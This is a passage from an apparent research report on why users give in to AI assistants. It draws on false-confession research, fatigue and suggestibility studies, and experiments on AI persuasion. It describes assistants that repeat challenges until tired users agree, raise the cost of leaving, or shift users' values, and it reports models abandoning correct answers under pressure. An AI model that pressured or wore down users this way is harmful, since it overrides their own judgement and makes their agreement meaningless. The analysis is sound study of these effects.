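Hardly anyone can check 300 answers, and checking them all would remove much of the point of deferring. Ruth can rely on checks by others, such as tests her hospital ran before it bought the software, just as she trusts a thermometer she has never tested. She shouldn't rely on the assistant's fluency or her own feeling of confidence. In Shaw and Nave's studies, people were more confident when they could consult the assistant, and no less confident when it was wrong.

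A record of this kind requires a right answer to compare with, so it can't cover a user's own values. Anthropic's summary gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job who, under Claude's influence, gives titles or pay more weight than she normally would, at the expense of the creative fulfilment she actually values. The assistant may have made no factual mistake, but it has still replaced the standard by which she would judge her decision.

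Most real decisions mix facts and values. Ruth's decision depends partly on facts, such as whether the head of department controls the rota and how people usually feel a year after moving into management. Her colleagues know the answer to the first question better than any assistant does, but she might reasonably take an assistant's word on the second if it had good data. Her decision also depends on how much she values a quiet evening, which an assistant can't look up.

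People sometimes accept guidance on values from a religious teacher or an older friend, and this can be reasonable. They may have watched the friend live well for thirty years, which gives them a kind of track record to go on. Sharma and colleagues also allow that adults sometimes choose to submit to another's authority. But Ruth can't judge an assistant by how it has lived, and its information about her life is limited to what she has typed. She can treat its answer to a question about her values as a suggestion to think over, but she has little reason to adopt it just because the assistant gave it.

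Reasonable deference must also be able to stop. Ruth should be able to name something that would make her trust the assistant less, such as two wrong doses in a month or a warning from a colleague whose judgement she respects that it is unreliable with children. If nothing would, she has stopped treating its record as evidence, and her deference begins to look like that of the Deferential Wife, whose reasons all refer back to her husband.

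Willingness to withdraw trust does little good if people never learn about mistakes. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first study may have been willing, but nobody told them which answers were wrong. Even when people received feedback and had money at stake, they followed 57.7% of the wrong answers they had asked for. To catch a mistake, people have to work out the answer at least roughly, and they often consult an assistant because they can't or don't want to do that.

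An assistant has the right to direct someone only if a person or institution that holds that right has passed it on. A hospital might do this by telling its pharmacists to follow the software's double-entry rule. Ruth can ask her manager whether the hospital has done so. If it hasn't, the software's instruction is only advice, however firmly it is worded. If it has, Ruth may have to follow the rule, but she can still think it is a bad one.

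## Fatigue and giving in to end an exchange

A user can also give in to an assistant that she neither trusts nor feels bound to obey. Suppose Ruth is arguing with an assistant past eleven at night, with an early shift the next day, and types "OK, you're right." Tiredness could have led to that reply in two ways. It may have made her less able to resist, so that she lost track of her own reasons or missed a weak step in the assistant's argument. Or she may have been able to keep arguing but agreed just to end the conversation.

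*How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* (Krizan and Curran, 2024) distinguishes two effects of fatigue and sleep loss on suspects under police questioning. An exhausted suspect wants rest and avoids effort, so he may go along with the interrogator just to get away. Losing sleep also impairs attention, working memory and flexible thinking, which may confuse a suspect so much that he believes the accusation.

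If Ruth only wants to get to bed, she would still refuse if a yes had serious consequences. But if tiredness has impaired her judgement, she may say yes anyway because she fails to notice those consequences. She may also not realise that she is impaired, since, according to Krizan and Curran, how sleepy people feel is an imperfect guide to how badly they perform.

### When giving in makes sense

Suppose Ruth expects three more objections and thinks each would take two minutes to answer. If she holds out, she loses six minutes of sleep. If she says yes, the worst likely result is that the assistant drafts a letter accepting the job, which she can delete in a few seconds. Giving in is then the sensible choice, unless she strongly dislikes saying things she doesn't believe.

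Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the assistant sends the letter, and that dealing with the consequences would take her five hours. Saying yes would then lose her 15 minutes on average (5% of 300 minutes), so she should not give in.

This reasoning can go wrong if she gives too much weight to immediate relief. People tend to value an outcome less the further away it is, which psychologists call temporal discounting. Farrugia (2025), in *False Confessions*, applies this to interrogation, where confessing appears likely to end the questioning now and any punishment comes later. Interrogators can strengthen the effect by playing down the likely charges.

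### Why innocent people confess

False confessions are the best-documented cases of people giving in to end something unpleasant. The US National Registry of Exonerations lists more than 3,600 wrongly convicted people who have since been cleared. Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025), in *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, report that 13% of them had confessed. They use a scheme that Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman introduced in 1985, which divides false confessions into three types:

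- Voluntary: a person confesses without any pressure from the police. Some want notoriety, and about 200 people confessed to kidnapping the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby in 1932. Others are protecting the real culprit.
- Compliant: a suspect knows he is innocent but confesses to escape the situation, avoid a harsher punishment or gain a reward. The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson, who also devised a scale of suggestibility under questioning, found that the reward could be as small as sleep, a phone call or going home.
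- Internalised: a suspect comes to believe that he may have committed the crime, and sometimes "remembers" doing it.

In a compliant confession, a suspect gives in to end the interrogation without believing the confession. In the Central Park jogger case of 1989, five teenagers confessed after long interrogations and immediately retracted their confessions, which suggests that they had never believed them. Courts convicted them anyway and cleared them in 2002.

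Peter Reilly made an internalised confession. In 1973, when he was 18, he found his mother dead. Police questioned him for hours and told him that he had failed a lie-detector test and that the test could not be wrong. He began to doubt himself, and later said, "Well, it really looks like I did it." He then described a vivid false memory of killing her. Deutsch and Gerard had wondered what people would do if an infallible instrument contradicted their own eyes, and Reilly believed he was in nearly that position.

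Such a belief differs from what Kelman called internalisation because it depends on what the police have said and often doesn't last. For this reason, the researchers Richard Ofshe and Richard Leo prefer the term "persuaded" false confession. In this report's terms, Reilly's belief was closer to deference than to genuine agreement.

### What long interrogations show

Interrogations that end in false confessions can be extremely long. Krizan and Curran cite an analysis of 125 proven cases by Drizin and Leo, who could establish the length of the interrogation in only 44. The average in those 44 was about 16 hours, but a few very long interrogations raised it, and the median was 12 hours. By comparison, more than 90% of ordinary American interrogations last less than two hours.

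Danial Williams, a sailor, falsely confessed to murder between five and six in the morning, after 11 hours of questioning. He may have been too exhausted to think clearly, or he may have wanted the questioning to stop.

Schneider, Geven and Schell-Leugers (2026), in *European exonerations*, write that longer and more frequent questioning is harder to resist and makes a suspect more likely to confess simply to end it. That is plausible, but the lengths of the interrogations alone don't prove it. An interrogation usually ends soon after the suspect confesses, so someone who resists for a long time will have a long interrogation whether or not its length finally makes him confess. Registries of wrongful convictions also miss innocent suspects who endured long interrogations without confessing.

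Experiments offer better evidence that the style of questioning matters. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) combined 29 laboratory studies, mostly of American college students. Some interrogators used an accusatorial approach, which assumes guilt and presses for a confession. Others simply asked whether the person had done it, or tried to build rapport and gather information.

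The odds of a false confession were about three times as high with the accusatorial approach as with simple questions, and more than four times as high as with information-gathering. If 20% of innocent people confessed when simply asked, about 43% would confess under the accusatorial approach. The accusatorial approach didn't draw more true confessions than information-gathering did, and may have drawn fewer, though that difference was not statistically significant.

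### After a night without sleep

In *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*, Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of tiredness directly. They had 88 students do computer tasks and warned them repeatedly that pressing the Escape key could destroy data. About a week later, the students spent a night in the laboratory, where half slept for eight hours and half stayed awake.

In the morning, the researchers asked each student to sign a summary of what they had done in the laboratory. The summary falsely stated that the student had pressed Escape during the first visit. Anyone who refused saw the same statement again and was asked a second time to sign.

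| | Slept | Stayed awake |
|---|---|---|
| Signed at the first request | 8 of 44 (18%) | 22 of 44 (50%) |
| Refused once, then signed | 9 of 36 (25%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Signed in total | 17 of 44 (39%) | 30 of 44 (68%) |

Most of the difference appeared at the first request, so lack of sleep mainly made people give in sooner. Many of those who signed hardly resisted.

Frenda and colleagues suggest that sleep loss makes it harder to foresee consequences, control impulses and resist suggestion. In support of this, sleep loss had a larger effect on students who had earlier given quick, wrong answers to puzzles such as the bat-and-ball problem. Poor mood doesn't seem to have been the reason, since students who signed were in much the same mood as those who refused. Nearly all the students also passed a check that they were reading and understanding the material.

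But a student who has been up all night also has a stronger reason to want the session over. The odds of signing were 4.5 times as high among students who rated themselves very sleepy, which would be expected whether sleepiness impaired their judgement or just made them want to go to bed. Other students may have doubted their memory of a key they might have touched a week earlier. The signatures are consistent with all of these explanations.

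The stakes were also small. The students didn't know what would happen if they signed, and nobody had accused them of a crime. If they saw signing as a formality, it could have been a reasonable way to finish. The experiment shows that tired people give in more readily when agreeing seems to have minor consequences, but not that they would do so if they expected to go to prison.

### Tedious questions and Officer Schiller

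In *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations*, Heemskerk, Smalarz and colleagues (2025) tried to separate tiredness from the strain of repeatedly deciding whether to give in. They interviewed students about 20 kinds of past misbehaviour, such as illegally downloading music. The first experiment had 154 participants. The second had 486 and covered more serious acts, including assault.

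In the "interrogation" group, every denial led to 32 tedious follow-up questions. Students could avoid them by admitting the behaviour, but the interviewer warned that many admissions would mean meeting a police officer (no such officer existed). Each student in a second group was paired with one in the interrogation group and got the same follow-up questions as that partner, regardless of their own answers, but no warning. A control group got neither the follow-up questions nor the warning.

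The students then worked on anagrams that, unknown to them, had no solution. They could stop whenever they liked, and the researchers treated quitting sooner as a sign of weakened self-control. In the second experiment, only about half of the students did the anagrams after the interview. The table shows how long, on average, they kept trying.

| Group | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
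| Interrogation: tedious questions after each denial, and the police warning | 8.8 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
| The same tedious questions, whatever the answers | 10.0 minutes | 10.0 minutes |
| Control | 11.8 minutes | 10.2 minutes |

Heemskerk and colleagues found a statistically significant trend across the three groups in both experiments, and they conclude that the effects of fatigue and the pressure of deciding add together. However, when three groups are of similar size, a test for a straight-line trend depends almost entirely on the difference between the two outer groups. It therefore provides very little evidence about the middle group, which shows the effect of tedious questions alone. In the second experiment, that group gave up only about 11 seconds sooner than the control group.

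No difference between any two groups in either experiment remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. With both experiments combined, the interrogation group gave up 143 seconds sooner than the control group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It also gave up sooner than the group with only the tedious questions, but this difference was significant only after the researchers excluded students who had guessed what the study was about.

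So the study is better evidence that the whole ordeal had an effect than that fatigue did. It also doesn't show that deciding was the tiring part, because only the interrogation group had a meeting with a police officer to worry about. All the students expected another 20 questions after the anagrams, so some may have been saving their energy. Giving up early on a puzzle with no solution is also little evidence of bad judgement.

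The second experiment also tested whether people who start out tired give in more. Some students did the anagrams before the interview, which should have used up some of their self-control. In the interrogation group, these students admitted to 4.4 behaviours on average, compared with 5.1 for students who did the anagrams afterwards. The difference was not significant and went in the opposite direction from the prediction.

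### Whether self-control runs out

Heemskerk and colleagues based their study on the theory of "ego depletion", which the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced in 1998. According to this theory, self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In a typical experiment, some participants start with a task that demands self-control and others with an easier version, and then everyone does a second, demanding task.

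If the theory is right, a person who has spent the day controlling herself should find it harder to resist an argument in the evening. Early experiments seemed to support this. Wheeler, Briñol and Hermann reported in 2007 that students who had just done a task requiring self-control were more persuaded by weak arguments for an unwelcome policy.

The general effect looks less solid than it once did. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall that their earlier analysis of the published studies found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology. But journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, which can make it look larger than it is. *Cognitive Reserve?* reports that when other researchers corrected for this bias in the same 198 comparisons, the effect disappeared and even reversed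 slightly.

New experiments did not support the ego-depletion effect. *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions* (Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski, 2019) reports that a preregistered replication across many laboratories, led by Hagger and Chatzisarantis, found an effect indistinguishable from zero. *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences* (Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues, 2016) also found no effect, despite using one of the most common tiring tasks to give the best chance of detecting one. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* looked for the effect in data from another large replication project and did not find it. In 2021, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues published another test across many laboratories, which also found an effect close to zero.

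Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, defend the theory by arguing that the test by Vohs and colleagues is not evidence for or against it. Other defenders have proposed that depletion affects only people who believe that willpower is limited. That idea came from an experiment with 60 people, and Carruth, Ramos and Miyake (2023), in *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?*, call its statistical evidence shaky.

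Heemskerk and colleagues suggest that their anagrams may not have mattered enough to students to deplete them. That may be true, but a theory that can explain a failure only afterwards, by saying that the first task wasn't tiring enough, doesn't help much in predicting when Ruth will give in.

Much of what we know about tired people doesn't depend on this theory. Going without sleep impairs thinking, and it is a much larger disturbance than a few minutes of puzzles. Sleep-deprived people also choose easier activities when they can. And people can decide that an argument isn't worth having while they still have plenty of self-control, as Ruth might if she would rather save hers for getting up at six.

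### Easy answers in surveys

People also give answers that take less effort when nobody is pressing them. In 1991, the psychologist Jon Krosnick described how this happens in surveys. To answer a question carefully, a person has to work out what it means, search her memory, form a judgement and fit it to the available options. When that is more work than she cares to do, she may settle for an answer that is good enough. Krosnick called this satisficing, a term he borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon.

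One way to satisfice is to agree with whatever the survey states. Krosnick suggested that people asked about a statement first look for reasons it might be true, and that a tired or bored respondent stops there. He expected this to happen more when questions are hard, and when respondents are less able or motivated to answer them.

These respondents acquiesce but don't capitulate, because they never resisted. They can also save effort by choosing "don't know" or giving every item the same rating. Fatigue makes people more likely to choose whatever takes the least work, which in a survey may or may not be agreement.

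### What remains when a user can leave

We can't use the false confession rates in these studies to estimate how often users give in to an assistant. Ruth isn't in custody, nobody has lied to her about evidence or kept her awake, and her whole conversation may take ten minutes.

A chat can still pressure a person in one of the ways an interrogation does, by bringing more of what they want to avoid each time they refuse, until they agree. An assistant that answers every refusal with another objection and drops the subject as soon as the user agrees creates the same incentive, even if nobody designed it to.

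Unlike a suspect, Ruth can also close the laptop. How much that helps her depends on the exit cost, meaning what she would lose, or expects to lose, by leaving without agreeing. If the exit cost is zero, she has no need to say yes in order to end the conversation. If she types "you're right" anyway before closing the window, she is probably being polite. But leaving can be costly in several ways:

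- An unfinished task. The assistant has rebuilt half of next month's rota and wants her to accept its plan for weekend cover before it continues. If she leaves, she has to finish the rota by hand.
- A service that only the assistant provides. If the hospital accepts holiday requests only through the assistant, she can walk away from its suggestion of different dates, but she won't get her holiday.
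- A form that needs an answer. The page won't let her submit an order until she ticks a box saying that she agrees with the recommendation.

Whether she gives in depends on the loss she expects. If she believes closing the window will delete an hour's work, she may give in to protect it, even though the software has already saved everything.

The form is the most extreme of these cases. If people cannot place the order without ticking the box, everyone who needs the order will tick it whatever they think, so the tick is no evidence that they agree.

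### When tired users refuse advice

People report that using AI tires them. Miranda, Parreño and Rivera (2026), in *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts*, collected accounts from 1,054 students at three universities in the Philippines. The most common complaint was mental overload from the amount of text and from having to check it. 72 students described mental exhaustion after checking many outputs, and 41 said they had to keep rereading because the AI gave different answers.

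These numbers can't be used to estimate how common such fatigue is, because the questions invited complaints. The study asked students whether they had ever felt "tired, overwhelmed, or unmotivated" when using AI tools and, in a separate question, how frequent use had harmed their learning. It also didn't test whether tired students accept more of what an AI tells them. Some might hand in the output without checking it, but others might stop using AI.

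There is some evidence that mounting effort can make people take less advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, start from the idea that every recommendation adds work, because the user has to compare it with her own view and decide whether to follow it. They cite earlier research in which radiologists in two of three hospital departments found this so burdensome that they stopped considering the AI's input. Clinicians who see too many computer alerts likewise begin to ignore them.

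In their own experiment, 455 people made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. For each decision, they gave an initial answer, read an AI's advice if there was any, and then confirmed or changed their choice. Some participants got advice on every decision, while the others got none on two of the middle four. The advice was always sound, and nobody learned whether their answers were right. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's choice on the last two decisions.

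| How participants rated their own financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes gave no advice |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

People who considered themselves skilled followed the AI more if it had sometimes kept quiet. The small drop among everyone else may have been due to chance.

Self-rated experts who got advice every time seem to have become less receptive to it over time. On decisions where their first answer was poor, the share who accepted the advice fell from 56.7% to 41.4%. In the group whose AI sometimes gave no advice, the share rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. These figures come from few people, and the fall was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.082).

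Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the pattern to mental burden. Self-rated experts reported less burden when the AI sometimes kept quiet (2.1 rather than 2.6 on a five-point scale), while everyone else reported the same amount either way. Across all participants, each extra point of burden was associated with about 20% lower odds of accepting advice. But burden accounted for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points by which the experts' acceptance increased. The researchers measured burden at the end, so people who had rejected the advice may have remembered it as more of a nuisance.

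This only appears to contradict the idea that tired people give in, because a tired person looking for the easiest way to finish would reject the advice. After reading it, participants saw their own first answer already filled in, so they could reject the advice just by confirming that answer, and the AI never objected. Accepting the advice meant changing their answer and probably also thinking about whether the advice was better.

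In Shaw and Nave's study, a 30-second time limit did not make people more likely to follow the machine's wrong answers.

Ruth's pharmacy work could tire her in the same way that the radiologists' work tired them. If she can dismiss a dosage warning with one click, by the fortieth warning of the day she may dismiss it without reading it, even if it is right. When the career assistant meets each refusal with a new objection that same evening, agreeing is the easiest reply.

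## Whether repeated challenges test users or wear them down

The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, which Gisli Gudjonsson introduced in 1984, comes close to measuring the effect of repetition alone. It has two versions with different stories. In one, a couple saves a boy from a bicycle accident. An interviewer reads the story aloud, and the participant says everything she remembers, once straight away and again after about 50 minutes. The interviewer then asks 20 questions, 15 of which are misleading, such as whether the couple had a dog or a cat when the story mentions no pets. However well the participant has done, the interviewer tells her firmly that she has made a number of errors and should try to be more accurate, and then asks all 20 questions again.

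Biondi, Mazza and colleagues (2020), in *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly*, define the main scores:

- Yield 1: the number of misleading questions, out of 15, to which the participant gives in the first time.
- Yield 2: the same count the second time, after the criticism.
- Shift: the number of answers, out of all 20, that she changes between the two rounds.

Suppose Ruth gives in to four misleading questions in the first round (Yield 1 = 4) and eight in the second (Yield 2 = 8), and changes six answers in all (Shift = 6). Shift counts changes in either direction, so she may have made five new mistakes and corrected an old one (4 + 5 − 1 = 8). Or she may have made four new mistakes and changed two answers to questions that weren't misleading. Shift shows how easily criticism gets her to change her answers, but we have to compare the two Yield scores to see whether the criticism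 made her answers worse.

Ruth would be more suggestible than most people. *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* (Hein, Scheuble and colleagues, 2021) cites a sample of 157 people from the general population who took the test face to face. They gave in to an average of 4.6 of the 15 misleading questions at first (Yield 1). Being criticised and asked again raised the average to 5.6 (Yield 2), and they changed an average of 2.9 answers (Shift).

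### Repetition and criticism

The second round adds more than repetition, because the participant has just heard that she made mistakes. Everyone hears this regardless of their answers, but she doesn't know that. If she believes it, she has a reason to think again.

Baxter, Charles and colleagues (2012), in *The relative influence of leading questions and negative feedback on response change*, tested the effects of criticism and leading questions separately. Participants answered either leading or non-leading questions and heard either criticism or a neutral remark between rounds. Criticism significantly affected Shift scores, but leading questions did not. Participants who received criticism but no leading questions changed about 10% of their answers. In an experiment with 56 people, Bain and Baxter (2000) found higher Shift scores when the interviewer was abrupt rather than friendly.

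Criticism from a computer can have this effect too. In *Computer assessment of interrogative suggestibility*, Gorassini, Harris and colleagues (2006) had a computer give the test, and critical feedback again produced more Shift than neutral feedback, and more than is usual for the scale. The 560 students whom Hein and colleagues tested online had an average Shift of only 1.8, but they could read the story for as long as they liked and pick their answers from a list that included "I do not know". So an assistant that tells Ruth she has misjudged her situation, without saying how, might unsettle her more than one that politely repeats its point about money.

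Many people who change their answers don't believe the new ones. *Reducing interrogative suggestibility* (Szpitalak and Polczyk, 2020) describes a study in which Mastroberardino and Marucci asked participants, after the test, where they had first encountered each detail. Participants who had accepted a detail but knew it came from the questions rather than the story had presumably gone along without believing it. Such compliance was the more common explanation for Shift, while confusion about the story played a larger part in Yield.

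### What a compliment can do

Szpitalak and Polczyk also tested 145 participants to see whether confidence protects people. During the 50-minute wait, three groups wrote about their greatest achievements and then received invented praise, one group for memory, another for independence of judgement, and the third for both. A control group described their route to the laboratory and received no praise.

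| Praise before the questions | Average Yield | Average Shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| For memory | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| For independent judgement | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| For both | 4.4 | 3.1 |

All three kinds of praise cut Shift by about a third, but only praise for memory, alone or in combination, reduced Yield. Szpitalak and Polczyk think this is because people give in to leading questions when they doubt their memory, while a demand to try harder also puts them under social pressure, which they can resist if they think of themselves as independent.

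This complicates any challenge test that relies on repetition. The false praise didn't improve anyone's judgement or memory of the story, but an observer who took steady answers as a sign of competence would have rated the praised participants higher. The cause of the effect is uncertain, because writing about achievements may have helped as much as the praise did, and the groups spent the wait on different tasks. Either way, about a third of the Shift in the control group seems to have depended on how people felt about themselves at the time.

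### Ten challenges in a row

The Gudjonsson scale repeats its questions only once, but an assistant can keep repeating its questions for hours. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what might happen.

In a hypothetical example, an assistant repeatedly challenges 100 users who are reasons-responsive and 100 who aren't, without offering any new reason. At each challenge, a user who is still refusing has a chance *p* of giving in, which is 8% for reasons-responsive users and 20% for the others. If *p* stays the same, the expected share of a group that has given in after *n* challenges is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

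| Challenges so far | Reasons-responsive users who have given in | Other users who have given in | How many times as common giving in is among the others | How many times as common holding out is among the reasons-responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 20% | 2.5 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 22% | 49% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 34% | 67% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 57% | 89% | 1.6 | 4.0 |

Giving in is evidence here that a user isn't reasons-responsive, because the assistant has offered no reason to change her mind. That evidence weakens with repetition: after one challenge, giving in is 2.5 times as common among users who aren't reasons-responsive as among those who are, but after ten it is only 1.6 times as common. Holding out becomes more informative over the same period, which might favor persisting, but by the tenth challenge the assistant has pushed 57 of the 100 reasons-responsive users into saying something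 they don't believe.

The likelihood that a user who gives in is reasons-responsive also depends on when they first give in. After seven challenges, about 56 of the reasons-responsive users are still refusing, compared with 21 of the others. At the eighth, 8% of the 56 and 20% of the 21 give in, or between four and five people from each group. From then on, someone who gives in for the first time is slightly more likely to be reasons-responsive than not.

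Fatigue would make repeated challenges an even worse test. If each refusal added four percentage points to every user's chance of giving in at the next challenge, 96% of the reasons-responsive users and 99% of the others would have given in after ten challenges. An observer could then learn almost nothing from a user's agreement about which group that user belonged to. Holding out would still be good evidence that a user was reasons-responsive, but only about five of the 200 users would have held out.

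Perhaps only the users who respond to reasons get tired, because they read every message carefully while the others skim. The figures after ten challenges would then be 96% and 89%, and most of the people still refusing would be those who had skimmed.

Differences between people within each group have the opposite effect. The model gives everyone in a group the same chance of giving in. Suppose that 80 of 100 reasons-responsive users never give in to bare repetition, while the other 20 have a 40% chance each time. The average at the first challenge is still 8%, but after ten challenges only about 20% have given in, because those who were going to give in did so early. If half of the users in the other group never give in and half have a 40% chance each time, about 50% of that group will have given in after ten challenges. Giving in is still 2.5 times as common in that group, as it was after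 one challenge. The observer learns little from repetition that a single challenge wouldn't have shown, but the users who were holding out haven't been worn down.

People differ in how suggestible they are. Biondi and colleagues gave the Gudjonsson scale to 172 Italians aged 55 and over, and the oldest group was the most suggestible on every measure, partly because of weaker memory. In Asch's line experiments, people who held out early went on holding out, which also fits the second version of the model better than the first. But Asch didn't ask participants to reconsider answers they had already given.

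### One message or a whole conversation

If an assistant changes minds by wearing people down, a conversation should work much better than a single message, and an assistant that only insists should do nearly as well as one that argues. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested both predictions in *Just the Facts*, in two experiments with 2,193 American adults who believed in a conspiracy theory.

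Each participant described the theory and the reasons for believing it. An AI model summed this up in a sentence, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how confident she was that the sentence was true. Most then had three rounds of chat with an AI (GPT-4 in the first experiment, GPT-5.2 in the second) that tried to talk them out of the theory. Afterwards they rated their confidence in the sentence again.

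In the first experiment, the standard conversation reduced belief by an average of 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6. The researchers also varied the conversation to find out which features mattered. In one group, they told the AI to persuade without evidence, counter-arguments or reasoning, while making clear that it thought the theory was false. Belief then fell by only 3.8 points. This group came closest to a series of bare challenges, though the AI also told stories and appealed to people's feelings, for example by asking them to think of the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other groups.

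Even the 3.8 points may overstate the effect of insistence. In the second experiment, people who chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, lowered their ratings by 1.4 points. The two figures come from different experiments and models, but the difference between them suggests that insisting without facts moved people by only two or three points.

None of the other changes clearly weakened the effect. When the AI kept its messages short, which halved the length of the conversation, belief fell by 13.8 points. If people had been agreeing because the volume of text wore them out, shorter messages should have worked less well. However, these comparisons could reliably detect only large differences, of about six or seven points.

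In the second experiment, some participants read a single message with the AI's response to their reasons and had no chance to reply. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for the full conversation. After adjusting for the small change in the unrelated chats, Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message kept 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. The later rounds may therefore have contributed anywhere from none of the effect to about two fifths of it. Any contribution didn't necessarily come from pressure, since the AI could use those rounds to present new evidence and answer what the person had just said.

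In the conversation group, 18 of 354 people (5.1%) dropped out, compared with 3 of 367 (0.8%) in the single-message group. If the AI's persistence annoyed some people into leaving, the average for those who stayed could exaggerate how well conversation works. The researchers checked this by assuming that no one who left had changed their mind, and the results were nearly the same. Dropout also matters because a study that lets people leave freely will record less capitulation than one that keeps them there.

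Like *Just the Facts*, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared the two formats. It found that conversations about British politics were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with one model and 52% more persuasive with another, so the message achieved about two thirds to 70% of the conversation's effect. Participants had to stay for only two turns to be paid but averaged seven, so most were probably not eager to leave.

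### Belief from one turn to the next

Comparing a person's belief before and after a conversation doesn't show when it changed. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people to rate their agreement with a claim after every message from GPT-5, which argued against their initial view. A typical claim was that social media are making people stupid. Most conversations lasted four turns.

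The researchers grouped 84 of these conversations by how people's beliefs changed over time. On a 100-point scale, people ended about 4 points closer to the AI's position in 44 of the conversations and about 44 points closer in the other 40. In the second group, most of the change came early, and people then moved partway back.

That is hard to reconcile with wearing down, which should change people's views little at first and more as their resistance fails. It looks more like people reacting to the strongest argument when they first hear it and then having second thoughts. Sasaki and Inaba's experiment on healthy eating offers similar evidence. Among people who talked only with the persuading agent, acceptance rose after the first turn but did not increase significantly between the third and fourth turns or between the fourth and fifth.

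The two paths may not be two kinds of people, because the method sorts conversations into groups whether or not a natural gap separates them. Moore and colleagues say the groups mainly reflect how far people moved overall. They also warn that asking for a rating after every message may encourage people to settle on an answer and stick to it.

Resistance can even grow over several encounters if people learn that an adviser is unreliable. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants learned the correct answer after each question. On the first question, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded 56% of those who disagreed with it, but on the fourth it persuaded only 35%. For an assistant that was always right, the figure rose from 80% to 95%. Each question was new, though, so participants were learning whom to trust rather than being pressed on a matter they had already settled.

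### What short, paid conversations leave out

These experiments differ from Ruth's situation in ways that would tend to hide wearing down. The participants had agreed to take part, expected a discussion and were paid for their time. Conversations in the study by Moore and colleagues were limited to ten minutes. Three or four turns may be too few for fatigue to matter. In the model above, a steady 8% chance of giving in at each challenge adds up to only 22% after three challenges.

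Moore and colleagues also excluded anyone whose messages averaged fewer than ten characters or whose replies took less than five seconds on average. That is a sensible way to remove careless participants, but it excludes some of the people most likely to reply without engaging, such as someone who types "ok" and "sure" until the assistant stops.

Another difficulty is that these studies asked people what they believed, and capitulating doesn't change a person's belief. The tired Ruth would write "you're right" in the chat and then give her old rating on the form. Costello and colleagues would correctly count her as unpersuaded, but her ratings wouldn't show that she had given in.

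People's actions may therefore reveal more than their stated beliefs. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. The conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that increased signing most. Where people said they had learned more, their attitudes changed more, but the increase in signing was no larger. Some people may have signed without being any more convinced, perhaps to end the request. The result doesn't prove that they acquiesced, since people who already support a cause may only need a prompt to sign.

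Checking whether a change of opinion lasts doesn't reliably distinguish acquiescence from persuasion either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of an AI on people's attitudes fell from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points when measured again 5 to 10 months later. Someone who agreed only to end the conversation should revert to her earlier view, but so may someone who was sincerely persuaded and then forgot the reasons. A change that lasts is better evidence of real persuasion, and Costello and colleagues note that the drop in conspiracy belief in their earlier work lasted at least two months.

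Longer records of repeated conversations are starting to appear. *Talk2AI* (2026) contains more than 30,000 turns, with measures of persuasion from each session, and should help show whether people give in more readily to an assistant that returns to a subject. But people who return for another session of a study have chosen to, and nobody has yet tested what happens when a person wants to stop and the assistant keeps going.

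### Ten rounds of pressure on a language model

Researchers can challenge AI systems as often as they like, and they have run long tests that repeat a challenge without adding new arguments. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), GPT-4o made a correct medical decision and then faced the same pressure ten times. When the pressure was plain disagreement, the model abandoned its decision at some point in 22.7% of cases, but it usually returned to the right answer after about one round. Pressure that named a particular wrong answer changed its decision less often, but the changes lasted longer.

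The model's first change typically came around the fourth to sixth round. This is what one would expect even if the model were no easier to sway in the tenth round than in the first, so it does not necessarily support the study's view that continued pressure gradually weakens a correct decision. With a constant chance of about 2.5% per round, the model would change its answer in 22.7% of cases over ten rounds, and in those cases the first change would come after 5.3 rounds on average.

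Other experiments give clearer signs that models yield more as challenges continue. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), models became more likely to adopt the user's side in a debate as the user kept rebutting them over ten turns. They also became more likely to satisfy users' immediate wants at the expense of the users' long-term goals.

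Bare challenges are also a poor way to improve a model's answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that they made models drop correct answers but didn't lead them to fix wrong ones. A useful test would lead a model to reconsider its wrong answers and keep its correct ones.

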